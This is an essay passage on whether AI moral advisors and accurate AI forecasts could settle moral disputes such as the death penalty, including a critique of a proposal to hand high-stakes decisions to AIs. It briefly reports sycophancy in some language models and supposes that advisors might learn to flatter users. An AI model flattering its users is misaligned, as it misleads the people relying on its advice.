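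Their other main objection is that people would judge the advice with the same biases the advisor is supposed to correct, following what suited them and rejecting the rest. This would reduce the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An advisor that learned from its users' reactions might even stop giving unwelcome advice. Liu, Moore and colleagues compare its users to a young man Jean-Paul Sartre described, who is torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest for advice, he probably already knows what that priest will say, so he largely decides the answer by choosing whom to ask.

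In later experiments, chatbots shifted many users away from their original political views, which suggests that people are more open to unwelcome information from an AI than this objection implies. But researchers chose the chatbot in most of those experiments. Sartre's point applies better when people choose for themselves, as users of X do between Grok and Perplexity. Researchers have also since found sycophancy in some language models, which resembles the predicted tendency of advisors to learn to flatter their users.

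*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes an advisor built from several language models. Other scholars want advisors to question users instead of instructing them, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026). Such an advisor could ask Tom why he would accept four murders to avoid one execution, and ask Maya whether she would feel the same if the condemned person were her brother. These questions might bring their thresholds closer together by changing their values, but the AI's superior knowledge of the facts would contribute little.

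### Should accurate predictions earn moral trust?

Another argument for trusting an AI on moral questions is based on its record of predictions. Suppose an AI publishes forecasts of how ten new laws will affect crime, and all ten prove accurate. People who had suspected it of political bias would then have good reason to trust its next forecast. They could check the record themselves, without relying on experts they distrust. If the AI understands the consequences of our actions so much better than we do, perhaps we should trust its moral judgments too.

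The argument is strong for factual claims, but it doesn't extend as easily to moral verdicts. Events can show that an AI correctly predicted that each execution would prevent one murder, but not whether preventing one murder justifies an execution. We already make this distinction with human experts. A doctor who can accurately predict how long a patient will live with and without a painful treatment hasn't shown that the extra months are worth the pain.

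An AI might predict what a person would believe after long and careful reflection, which comes closer to moral advice than other kinds of prediction do. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that if you would reject something on reflection, you have a reason to reject it now, just as you have a reason not to drink something you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. Researchers could partly test such predictions by asking people to think about a question for a month and then asking what they believe. But the person with the drink would change their mind because they learned a fact, while someone who reflects on the death penalty for a month may only become better at defending a mistake. An AI that helped people reflect could also steer them towards the conclusion it had predicted.

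Bentham's Bulldog goes further than the supporters of moral advisors and wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, once they have shown that they are safe, good at philosophy and successful in less important tasks, such as running a company. The essay concedes that people might not believe an AI whose moral answers differed from their own, and treats this as a reason to let the AI decide. The proposal therefore aims at the right verdict, whether or not the public agrees. The tests may not be good enough, however. Running a company well shows that an AI can achieve a goal, but not that it can tell which goals are worth achieving. The essay also suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers who disagree about ethics may disagree about that too.

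### What gives the hopeful argument some force

People's habit of bending the facts to suit their values shows that facts matter to them, though it is usually a reason for pessimism. If Tom cared only about principle, he would not need to believe that executions save nobody. On Kunda's account, people need a plausible case for what they want to believe, so better evidence should make convenient beliefs harder to keep. Someone who has always defended the death penalty as a way to save lives, and then learns that it saves none, must either change position, as at least some people will, or openly defend it on other grounds.

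People may want the facts on their side only to win arguments, but that makes sense only if their audience cares about facts. A politician who can no longer claim that executions save lives may lose some voters, even if the politician's own view never depended on the claim.

Opinion could also shift across generations without many individuals changing their minds. A person who has defended the death penalty for 30 years has more to lose by abandoning that position than a teenager who has never thought about it. If an AI had established the facts beyond reasonable doubt, young people could take them into account from the start. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people generally accept handing the future to later generations, even though they expect to disagree with some of those generations' values. But young people also get values and news sources from family and friends, so they may pick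 up the convenient beliefs too. And a change of opinion between generations is not necessarily an improvement.

Institutions may be able to act on facts that many individuals resist. The judges in Kahan's experiment, for example, applied the law the same way whatever their own values. A legislature could use such professional habits by separating the moral question from the factual one. It might first pass a law ending executions unless each one prevents at least two murders, then ask an independent body, with an AI's help, to estimate how many each prevents. Legislators would answer to voters for the threshold, and neither side could adjust it after seeing the estimate.

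Both sides would still have to accept the procedure before knowing which side it would favour. Voters who disliked the outcome could also overturn it, as Nebraska voters did with the repeal of the death penalty.
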